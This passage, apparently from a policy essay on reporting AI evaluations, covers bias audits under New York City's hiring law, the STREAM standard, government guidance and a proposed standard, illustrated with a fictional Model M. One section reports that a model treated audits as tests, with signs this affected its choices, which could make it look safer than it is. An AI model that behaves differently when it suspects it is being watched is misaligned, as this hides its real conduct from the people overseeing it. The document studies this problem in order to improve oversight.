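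An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website. The summary must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these documents "disparate impact audits" because they measure only one type of bias and cover only race and gender.

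The law's choice of cut-off is a serious weakness. When a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for the whole sample. In the earlier example, the median might be 53, with 54 people from group A and 46 from group B above it, so the auditor would report a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 70, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.60, but the auditor doesn't have to report it. An auditor could therefore follow the rules exactly and still give job seekers a reassuring ratio for a cut-off the employer doesn't use.

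In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other companies didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their tools.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.80. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. An audit that compares many groups, some of them small, will sometimes find a low ratio by chance, so these ratios don't prove discrimination. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

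An audit may include little data from the employer that posts it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the one posting the audit. Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data, as 16% of the reports did. One such audit used scores from a random number generator, which can show whether the auditor's software runs but not whether the tool is biased.

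Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has s known acceptances among n known applicants, and u applicants are unknown, its selection rate lies between

s / (n + u) and (s + u) / (n + u)

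Suppose 20 more people applied in the earlier example without stating their group. If all 20 were in group B and none met the cut-off of 50, group B's rate would fall to 54/120, or 45%. With group A's rate unchanged at 60%, the impact ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.90. Across the audits that disclosed enough to calculate the range of possible ratios, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80.

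Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool accepted. If it accepted 12 of the 20, group B's rate would be at least 50% (54/108), and the ratio would be at least 0.83 if group A's rate stayed at 60%.

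Some companies presented these limited audits as general clearance. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although its public summary did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

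The New York State Comptroller concluded that the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the DCWP had examined 32 posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When they called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

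In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the DCWP to enforce the rules more aggressively under its new commissioner and with a larger budget, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But better enforcement of the existing rules would still produce audits that use the median cut-off.

Federal support for these measurements is also shrinking. In July 2026, the EEOC voted to publish a proposal to stop requiring employers to report staff demographics (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). New York's audits use the racial categories from those reports. By October, the agency was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths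 rule. A company that cites the rule should also state the ratio and the cut-off, so that readers can still interpret the result if the rule is withdrawn.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Meding and Hagendorff recommend that testers correct for the number of comparisons they make. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by that number. For 134 attributes, the 5% level becomes about 0.04%, and the confidence intervals widen. The table gives their results for race in the medical data.

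| Measure | Gap (points) | Uncorrected interval | Corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant before the correction, but only the gap in selection rates is significant afterwards. The correction protects against false accusations from someone who searched through 134 attributes. It also lets a company hide a disparity by adding irrelevant attributes to the analysis, which makes every real gap harder to confirm. Correcting for five attributes instead of 134 would give an interval of about −11.3 to −1.5 for the gap in error rates, which would still be significant. The tester therefore has to list the attributes in the registered plan, and should limit them to groups that someone has a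 reason to worry about.

A nonsignificant gap isn't evidence of fairness either. The corrected interval for equal opportunity includes no gap, but also a gap of 33 points. A company that wants to claim fairness should name the largest gap it considers acceptable and show that the whole interval is within that limit. If the limit were five points, none of the six intervals in the table would meet it.

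### Reporting the whole multiverse

A multiverse analysis makes it harder to hide an unfavourable choice, and it takes little computation when the model is already trained. Simson and colleagues analysed a random 1% of their 61,440 model designs and could identify the most important design choices almost as well as with the full set.

A company can still manipulate the results by choosing what goes into the grid. It could add 20 nearly identical settings that favour its model, then announce that the model passed in 95% of configurations. Averages can also mislead. In the hiring example, the results at the two cut-offs average 0.75, which describes neither an employer that uses a cut-off of 50 nor one that uses 70. If the company knows how customers will use a tool, it should give most weight to the results for that use and vary only what it doesn't know. Simson and colleagues also warn against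 using the method to search for the fairest-looking evaluation.

Black and colleagues suggest a test that a company can't tailor its model to. A regulator would run the model on a set of hypothetical people that the company hasn't seen, much as bank regulators test lenders against imagined crises. The regulator would have to replace the set regularly, since companies can learn to do well even on hidden data if they see enough results.

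### When people disagree about fairness

None of these remedies can determine which metric is right. In the first example, a qualified applicant from group B might care most about equal opportunity, which the system provides. An employer might care most about whether the people it accepts are qualified, and a civil rights group might care about selection rates. With more data, evaluators could measure each quantity better, but they still couldn't settle which one should take priority.

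Meding and Hagendorff doubt that testers should report every metric, because the results can contradict each other and confuse readers. They prefer a tester to report the metrics it can justify, though they accept that showing all of them can reveal hidden moral assumptions. Simson and colleagues want the full set of results for whichever metric the tester chooses. These positions are compatible, since a tester can name one main metric in advance, explain why it suits the decision, and publish the results for the other main criteria next to it.

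A developer could object that this will always make its system look bad, since any imperfect system will fail at least one criterion when base rates differ. Publishing the base rates partly answers this objection. A reader who knows that 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified can work out that equal error rates of 20% produce an impact ratio of 0.76. The reader may still object to the result, especially if the records of who is "qualified" reflect earlier discrimination. For example, past performance ratings from a manager biased against group B would make that group's base rate look lower than it is, and a system that matched those ratings perfectly would repeat the manager's bias.

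## Writing the report: a proposed standard

After the runs, the testers have the registered plan, the logs, the discarded prompts and every score. The developer then decides how much of this readers will see. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, one of the most detailed guides to that decision, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

### STREAM's criteria

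STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The harm the test relates to, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of items, who or what graded the answers, how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation techniques |
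| Model performance | 3 | Average and best scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under alternative conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and who the people were, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, predictions, time allowed for interpreting the results, disagreements |

Most criteria have a minimum level and a full-credit level. To meet the minimum on thresholds, for example, the developer states whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, the developer also gives the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, justifies them, and states whether it chose them before or after the run. A grader awards one point for full credit, half a point for the minimum and nothing for less.

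Some of the criteria would make it much harder to turn a score into a general clearance. Under the elicitation criteria, a developer has to describe how it tried to bring out the model's best performance and which safeguards were active at the time. Another criterion covers alternative test conditions, such as runs with one part of the set-up removed. Model M's developer could meet it by publishing the scores with and without tools side by side. Under STREAM's falsification criterion, the developer states what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion and whether it registered that condition beforehand. For Model M, the condition is a score of 20% in any configuration.

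A marker gives credit only for what the model report contains. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives human scores and the developer doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit for them. The reason for this rule is that a reader who has to assemble a configuration from four documents will probably miss part of it.

STREAM covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though McCaslin and colleagues think others could extend it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement fairly easily. It rates the reporting rather than the test, so a developer can earn full credit for a badly designed evaluation if readers can see the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They call it version 1 and expect to revise it.

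### What developers left out in 2025

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed at the time. The comparison uses 23 criteria instead of STREAM's 28, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automatic grading.

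For each criterion, Reed and colleagues counted whichever test met it best across the three reports. By this generous measure, developers at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight of those. No developer even partly met the other seven, which include sample questions, full details of elicitation and falsification conditions.

The accounts of individual tests scored much worse. OpenAI's account of the ProtocolQA test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, but its account of a set of long biological questions met only 8 of 22. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. The companies could have filled some of these gaps by copying each other. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

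A score can be almost impossible to interpret without a sample question. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan part of a project.

Two analysts marked most of the tests separately, the whole team settled their disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. But all three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that marking a report is partly subjective. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the counts can't be used to judge whether companies follow it.

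Developers have filled some of these gaps in 2026, though the evidence comes from individual reports, not another count. The Beam model's technical report gives the number of virology questions the testers used and experts' scores on the same questions. Anthropic's August risk report has separate sections on redactions and unreleased models, and lists four limitations of its misalignment analysis. The company's September system card still gives several scores of 100% without a margin of error.

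cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies a gap in the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic's method found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. Anthropic could investigate by running the same scenarios with fewer signs of a test, which would be an alternative condition of the kind STREAM covers.

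The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a related complaint, that companies often leave out the reasoning that links a score to a verdict. It argues that they usually don't explain why results on biological and cyber tests, which often look strong, should indicate safety.

### Guidance from government institutes

In July 2026, institutes from nine countries and the European Union published joint guidance for outside evaluators through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as the network's first best-practice document.

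Much of NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) concerns record-keeping. Evaluators should log which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. They should label every run as debugging, development or final, and note whether safeguards were on. They should report results with a measure of uncertainty, and worst-case statistics may suit a risk assessment better than averages.

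NAAIMES also calls pre-registration best practice. Its definition includes drafting and approving the results report before the testers begin setting up the model. This is useful because a developer that draws up the results table in advance has to leave a blank row for every configuration. Anyone who has the draft can then see if a row is missing from the final version.

NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and keeping the rest for the reported score, so that testers don't tune their prompts to the final test. On a 100-item test, however, that could leave only 25 items, and the 95% confidence interval would be entirely below a 20% threshold only if the model solved no more than one of them. NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. Model M's developer used 30 separate practice items and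 kept all 100 test items for the confirmatory run, which is a better division for a test of this size.

The NAAIMES guidance has large gaps for anyone writing a safety report. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, test safeguards, or test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also doesn't cover tests of agents, although NAAIMES thinks many of the same practices apply to them and its members plan to work on agents next.

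*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), recommends publishing as much as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should report the test's purpose and the kind of use it represents, the method, the model's settings, the limitations and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. STREAM's checklist doesn't include conflicts of interest. ISED also wants confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better.

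France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with few resources to start by asking what decision the test will inform and which results would change the next step. Writing down the answers gives the evaluator, in effect, a falsification condition.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report the tests of behaviour that STREAM and NAAIMES leave out. The company explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. It adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Readers therefore need to know which tests the company used and whether it ran any others.

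### The proposed standard

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking of any AI safety evaluation what the testers measured and what claims that supports. For example, spotting errors planted in a published protocol doesn't show that a model can help rescue a failed experiment. The table below lists what a developer should publish so that outsiders can answer both questions. It supplements rather than replaces STREAM, because readers still need the sample question, the grader and the human baseline.

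"Established" items are already in STREAM or in guidance from NAAIMES or ISED. "Extended" items take an existing requirement further. For bias evaluations, existing requirements include those in New York City's hiring law. "New" items go beyond all of these sources.

| Part | Item | Problem it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Registration and deviations: the dated plan, every departure from it, and the result under the original plan | Choosing the plan to fit the scores | Extended |
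| Core | Every configuration run, with its score, including runs on unreleased snapshots | Dropping unwelcome runs | Extended |
| Core | Sample counts: items, attempts at each, repeats and exclusions | Mistaking a short test for a clean record | Established |
| Core | Uncertainty: an interval, and whether it reflects variation between runs or between questions | Reading a lucky score as a pass | Established |
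| Core | Least favourable result, in the summary | Quoting only a configuration that passed | New |
| Core | Tests not done, with reasons | Reading silence as a good result | Extended |
| Capability | Budgets and curve: scores at several token budgets and the slope at the cap | Treating a score that was still rising as the model's limit | New |
| Capability | Safeguards: results with them on and off | Letting refusals hide a capability | Extended |
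| Capability | Tools provided and tools withheld | Mistaking a missing tool for a missing skill | Extended |
| Capability | Resources assumed: the attacker's skill, money and time | Testing for a weaker attacker than the claim covers | Extended |
| Bias | Groups: every group and combination compared, with the number of people in each and the number unknown | Hiding a disparity by merging or omitting groups | Extended |
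| Bias | Metrics: the main one, the reason for it, and results on the other main criteria | Picking whichever metric passes | Extended |
| Bias | Cut-offs: results at those that customers use | Passing at a cut-off that nobody uses | New |
| Bias | Spread: the lowest and highest results across the registered choices | Presenting one lucky analysis as the finding | New |

Several of the extensions make private records public. NAAIMES calls for evaluators to keep a record of discarded settings, but if that record is private, outsiders can't check whether the developer left out the 10M-token run. Under STREAM, a developer publishes results from alternative conditions but can choose which ones. The proposed item removes that choice. Under both STREAM and NAAIMES, a developer should state whether safeguards were on, while the proposal requires results with safeguards on and with them off.

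For bias evaluations, the proposed standard also includes results at the cut-offs customers use, which New York's law doesn't require. The item on the spread of results comes from multiverse analysis, which so far is mainly a research method.

Developers will probably object most to putting the least favourable result in the summary, and they have a reasonable statistical argument. A model whose true solve rate on such items is 15% has about an 11% chance of scoring 20% or more on any one 100-item run. If the developer tries five independent, equally capable configurations, the chance that at least one reaches 20% is about 43%. Because the rule selects the highest score, it exaggerates the danger, just as selecting the lowest score would understate it.

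Real configurations are not independent, so the exaggeration is smaller in practice. It also does less harm than reporting only the best score, because people who rely on that summary may never find out that there was a problem to investigate. A developer that thinks its worst score was bad luck can register a larger test and publish both results, losing only time. The summary should also state how many configurations the developer ran, so that readers can allow for luck.

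### Model M's completed report

The entries below use the registration, scores and repaired search tool from the earlier examples. The other details are also invented. For the bias items, suppose employers use Model M to score job applicants, and its scores match those of the hiring tool in the earlier example.

| Item | Entry for Model M |
|---|---|
| Registration and deviations | First part filed before the release version existed, second part just before the run. One deviation: in the single-attempt run at 10M tokens, the search tool returned empty pages for the first 60 items. The model solved 9 of them before the repair and 16 after it. |
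| Every configuration run | One attempt without tools, 12%; with tools, 16%; with 1M tokens, 19%; with 10M tokens, 27%; five attempts at 10M tokens, 34%. A run with safeguards on appears below. No other snapshot went through the test. |
| Sample counts | 100 items. Five attempts at each in the main configuration and in the run with safeguards on, one in the others. 60 repeats after the repair, no exclusions. |
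| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the main result: 25% to 44%, treating the items as a random sample of relevant tasks |
| Least favourable result | 34%, against a threshold of 20% (highest of five configurations) |
| Tests not done | Budgets above 10M tokens (cost); fine-tuning (no customer access); jailbreaks of the released version (planned for next month); laboratory work by novices (too dangerous) |
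| Budgets and curve | One attempt: 25% by 5M tokens and 27% by 10M. The slope at the cap is about 7 points per tenfold increase, but rests on two items. |
| Safeguards | Off: 34%. On: the model refused 94 items on every attempt, solved 3 and failed 3. |
| Tools | Provided: search, code execution, a file for notes. Withheld: open internet access, for safety. |
| Resources assumed | One person without specialist training, $10,000 and three months; 10M tokens cost $2 |
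| Groups | A and B, with 100 applicants each and none unknown |
| Metrics | Impact ratio, because employers use the scores to choose whom to interview. No error rates, because nobody knows which applicants were qualified. |
| Cut-offs | 0.90 at a cut-off of 50 and 0.60 at 70, which most customers use |
| Spread | 0.55 to 0.93 across two cut-offs and four wordings of the instructions |

The developer can no longer write "below the threshold" in the summary, because the summary must state the 34% figure. Under the same rule, the summary of the bias evaluation must state the ratio of 0.55.

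The entry on safeguards gives counts instead of a single score because the registered metric treats an item as solved if the model refuses it on every attempt. Under that rule, a model that helped with only 3 items with safeguards on would score 97%.

The entry on resources exposes a weakness in the plan. At $2 an attempt, an attacker with $10,000 could make 5,000 attempts at 10M tokens, but the developer tested only five per item. This doesn't change the verdict, because the model reached the threshold anyway. But if the main score had been 10%, the developer could not have ruled out the capability for an attacker with $10,000. It would have had to test more attempts or limit its claim to attackers with less money.

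### Hazardous and confidential details

Most entries in Model M's table would be of little use to an attacker, but the test items, the prompts that worked best and the transcripts of successful runs could be very useful. Developers may also train later models on published test items, which would make the test worthless.

ISED divides disclosure into three levels. The public gets enough to understand the result. Governments, evaluation networks and oversight bodies can see more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need everything, including any vulnerabilities an outside tester found. For Model M, the completed table would be public, an institute such as AISI would see the items, prompts and transcripts, and anyone who jailbroke the released version would send the method to the developer.

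Readers can learn a lot from a redacted test question. In a model answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a sample question about modifying a pathogen has the pathogen and the key steps blacked out. Readers can still see that the task calls for a detailed laboratory protocol, roughly how long each missing part is, and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for withholding a hazardous detail if it gives the detail to an independent third party and the model report includes a statement from that party. The value of this third-party attestation depends on what the third party saw and was free to publish.

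A METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), provides this information unusually clearly. It states that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and it calls the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication, but it redacted nothing. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor changes to wording and method but did not change its conclusions. A reader can infer that METR checked Anthropic's argument but did not rerun the tests behind it.

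The right to block publication is a serious problem even if a company never uses it. A developer could commission three reviews and publish the most favorable, much as it could pick among Model M's configurations. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September letter signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, calls for full editorial control for evaluators and no payment that depends on their findings. The signatories also want companies to use several evaluators and let them make their disagreements public. Anthropic's terms for the October review gave METR less than full editorial control, and METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

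A developer can reduce the problem of blocked reviews by naming its reviewers in the registration. If a registered reviewer's statement is missing from the model report, readers will know to ask why. The statement should cover what the reviewer saw, who paid for the work, what the developer could change, and whether the withheld details affect the conclusion.

Developers may also overuse confidentiality. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. That is understandable for the cost of training a model, but the number of tokens used in a test attempt reveals little about how the company built the model. A curve of performance against tokens could tell an attacker how much to spend, but anyone with access to the model can find that out by testing it. If a developer still wants to withhold a core item, it should keep the row in the table,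 mark it as withheld and name the body that has seen it.

### Cost and box-ticking

A safety team with a release deadline may worry that 14 more reporting items will make it miss the date. McCaslin and colleagues tried to design STREAM so that it would add little work to a rigorous evaluation. They found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria, and they supply a three-page template. Most of the items proposed here also take little work, because a developer that registered its plan and kept the logs NAAIMES recommends can copy the entries into the report.

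All of Model M's runs together, including the extra ones, would cost less than $2,400 at $2 for 10M tokens. Paying specialists to grade the answers would cost more. Excluding refusals, there would be 990 answers to grade. If two specialists each spend ten minutes on every answer, the grading takes 330 hours in total, or about four weeks of full-time work for each of them. The three weakest configurations account for 100 of those hours and can rarely change the verdict. A tester short of money should therefore register fewer weak configurations but still report every one it runs.

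NAAIMES does not settle which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize, and ISED says disclosure should be proportionate to the risk. A small company with a narrow product could reasonably complete only the core items and the part that applies to its test. For an outside group with one week of access, "not done" is an acceptable entry in most rows and takes seconds to write.

A more serious objection is that any checklist invites people to do the least that earns a tick, and ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming. Scoring by points would make this worse. With 23 applicable criteria, a developer could omit elicitation details, alternative conditions and falsification conditions altogether and still score 20 out of 23, or 87%. It could then advertise that score as a sign of quality, although readers could not judge how hard it had tried to find the capability.

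McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial answers by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For instance, a marker can ask whether a report states the question-writers' experience, rather than whether it describes how the test was developed. The proposed items go further by requiring mostly numbers and lists, which can be checked against the logs. If a developer lists five configurations and the logs contain a sixth, the list is false, whereas a description of "robust elicitation" may be too vague to check.

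The proposed standard should not produce a total score. Instead, a missing item should limit what the developer may conclude. For example, a developer that doesn't provide a curve or a list of tools can report the capabilities it found but can't rule out others. A developer could still honestly complete every row for a test that was too easy, too short or aimed at the wrong harm, but outsiders would have the figures they need to argue that the test was inadequate.

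## Wording the conclusion so that it keeps its conditions

Most people who hear about Model M will never open its completed report. They will see one sentence about it, often in someone else's summary, so the developer should write a sentence that stays accurate when people copy it. A bounded claim, meaning a conclusion that states its own conditions, can follow this pattern:

> We tested [model version] on [test] with [main conditions]. It [result, with uncertainty]. For [use or attacker], this means [conclusion].

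A one-sentence conclusion can't list every test condition, so the developer has to choose the ones that matter most, which are those that would reverse the verdict if they changed. For Model M, these are the token budget and whether the safeguards are on. Raising the token budget from 1M to 10M increased its score from 19% to 27%, crossing the 20% threshold. Switching the safeguards on cut the number of items it helped with from 34 to 3.

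The pattern also works for bias evaluations: "We compared Model M's scores for 100 applicants in each of two groups. At a cut-off of 70, the impact ratio was 0.60 (95% interval 0.36 to 1.00). Employers who use that cut-off should not assume that Model M treats the groups alike."

### Model M at three lengths

"Below the threshold" could become this headline:

> Model M exceeds danger threshold with safeguards off and 10M tokens

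The summary paragraph has room for the numbers:

> Model M solved 34 of 100 test items with its safeguards off, given five attempts at each and up to 10M tokens per attempt. Our threshold is 20%, so we treat the capability as present. With safeguards on, the model refused 94 items on every attempt and solved 3. We have not yet tested whether jailbreaks can bypass the safeguards.

The technical statement is for readers who may want to challenge the result:

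> We ran the release snapshot of Model M, with safeguards off, on all 100 items of the registered test. The model had search, code execution and a notes file, but no open internet access. It solved 34% of items at least once in five attempts of 10M tokens each (95% interval 25% to 44%, treating the items as a random sample of relevant tasks). This was the highest score of five configurations, and the others scored 12% to 27%. Larger budgets might raise the score. The test represents a person without specialist training who has $10,000 and three months, although that person could afford far more than five attempts. We did not test fine-tuning or jailbreaks.

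If a headline has room for only one condition, it should be "with safeguards off", because most readers will use only the public version.

A conclusion that states its conditions can still mislead if the developer chose flattering ones. "Model M scores below the threshold with 1M tokens" is accurate and specifies the token budget, but it leaves out the 34%. The developer has to start from the least favourable result and then word it carefully.

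### Four grades of conclusion

Developers often write that they found "no evidence" of a capability, which could mean that the model failed a thorough test, failed a weak one, or was never tested. Readers could tell which of these happened if developers used one of four specific phrases instead.

| Conclusion | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Not observed | The model did not do this in the runs described | The configuration and the number of attempts |
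| Ruled out under stated resources | A specified attacker could not do this with the model | Tests up to that attacker's budget, with a safety margin; an interval wholly below a rule-out threshold set in advance; reason to think the test would have exposed a capable model |
| Not ruled out | The model may or may not be able to do this | The results, and why they don't settle the question, such as an interval that includes the threshold or a compute curve that is still rising |
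| Not tested | Nobody ran a test that could answer the question | The reason for leaving it out |

Model M's main result needs none of these phrases, because the model exceeded the threshold. Describing its weaker runs as "below the threshold" left out the uncertainty in the scores and the conditions of the tests. The interval for the 19% score includes the threshold, so even for users limited to 1M tokens the right phrase is "not ruled out". The interval for the 12% score runs from about 7% to just under 20%, so on sampling error alone, the developer could rule out the capability for someone who makes a single attempt without tools, but hardly any attacker would keep to those limits.

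People easily confuse "not observed" with "ruled out". If a model fails a long task ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. No model had completed AISI's Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, until a new version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier failures that AI couldn't attack such systems would have been proved wrong by one model update. AISI avoided this confusion in December when, according to Thesis9, it noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

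A developer can move a conclusion from "not observed" to "ruled out" only by testing more. It may also have to move a conclusion back to "not observed", for instance when tokens become cheaper and an attacker can afford a larger token budget.

### When the safety argument rests on safeguards

A developer that finds a capability, or can't rule it out, can still argue that a release is safe because safeguards keep users from exploiting the capability. OpenAI needs this kind of argument for GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker would still get through if refusals were the only protection. The argument also depends on the company noticing such attackers. OpenAI refuses a broader range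 of requests from accounts it considers higher risk and has extended its monitoring of them. It also checked that jailbreaks found in earlier testing no longer worked and ran new rounds of automated attacks.

The claims "the model can't do this" and "our safeguards stop people using it for this" can each become false while the other stays true. A new jailbreak or a theft of the weights defeats the safeguards without making the model more capable. A better scaffold may give the model a new ability even though the safeguards work as well as before. If the weights are published, the claim about safeguards no longer holds at all because, as AISI points out, people can strip out the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors.

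If a developer writes only that the risk is "low", readers can't tell which events should worry them, and a regulator won't know whether to examine the capability tests or the company's security. The developer should write a separate sentence for each ground for its conclusion, such as "We have not ruled out that the model can do this" and "We consider the public version acceptable because of these safeguards, which we tested in these ways."

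Model M's developer would struggle with the second sentence. In the run with safeguards on, the testers sent the items as plain requests, and they won't test jailbreaks until next month. The developer can claim that Model M usually refuses when someone asks directly, but should describe its response to a determined attacker as "not tested".

### How academic papers lose their conditions

*Frontier Lag*, which Gringras and Salahshoor posted in May 2026 and revised in September, is still the largest count of claims that leave out their conditions. It covers 18,574 papers, selected from 112,303 candidates in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Each paper tested at least one named language model and reported a quantitative result. A language model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. Two people coded a smaller sample, which Gringras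 and Salahshoor used to correct the estimate of how many abstracts generalise.

For 3,052 of the full texts, it was possible to work out which settings, such as the reasoning mode, tools and scaffold, the paper should have reported. Only 36 of those papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied. Among papers to which each setting applied, 71.9% described how the model was prompted, but only 5.6% stated whether it had tools. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the test date, which matters because a company can change a model without changing its name.

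The 1.2% figure reflects a strict standard, since a paper fails if it omits even one setting. Some researchers who gave a model no tools probably saw no reason to say so. The share of papers that report every setting has also risen, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in the part of 2026 that the study covers.

Slightly more than half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, and over the same period the odds of doing so rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that these conclusions are false, because they didn't rerun any of the studies with newer models. In their invented example, a clinical paper tests a small, cheap model and a newspaper announces that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The newspaper leaves out a nine-word qualifier, "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search".

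The authors found no clear difference in how outdated the tested models were between papers with negative conclusions about AI and papers with positive ones. They had expected the negative papers to have tested more outdated models.

### An alarming result with missing conditions

Newspapers, like developers, can drop the conditions from a result, including when the result is frightening rather than reassuring. This happened after AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its Zero Energy range. The result has three important conditions. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which it says it does to measure maximum capability. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials.

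| Account | Condition in the title | Safeguards off | No security team | Set-up error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract of AISI's technical report | No | Yes | No | No |
| Geo News | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 陈 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thesis9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AISI kept the most important condition in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, but the news stories put their conditions lower down. The AFP story *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) mentions two of the three near the middle. The Chinese business journalist 陈 (2026) explains all three in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, but the headline reports only that OpenAI cracked the hardest "hacker exam" in five hours and that Britain is urging companies to check for vulnerabilities at once. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*,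 gives the safeguards condition directly below the headline, which is probably the best place for it if the headline has no room.

Benchmark.pl's headline *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) translates as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it". It refers to the model by the name of a familiar product and doesn't mention the simulation, so a reader could easily conclude that the public chatbot had breached real British defences.

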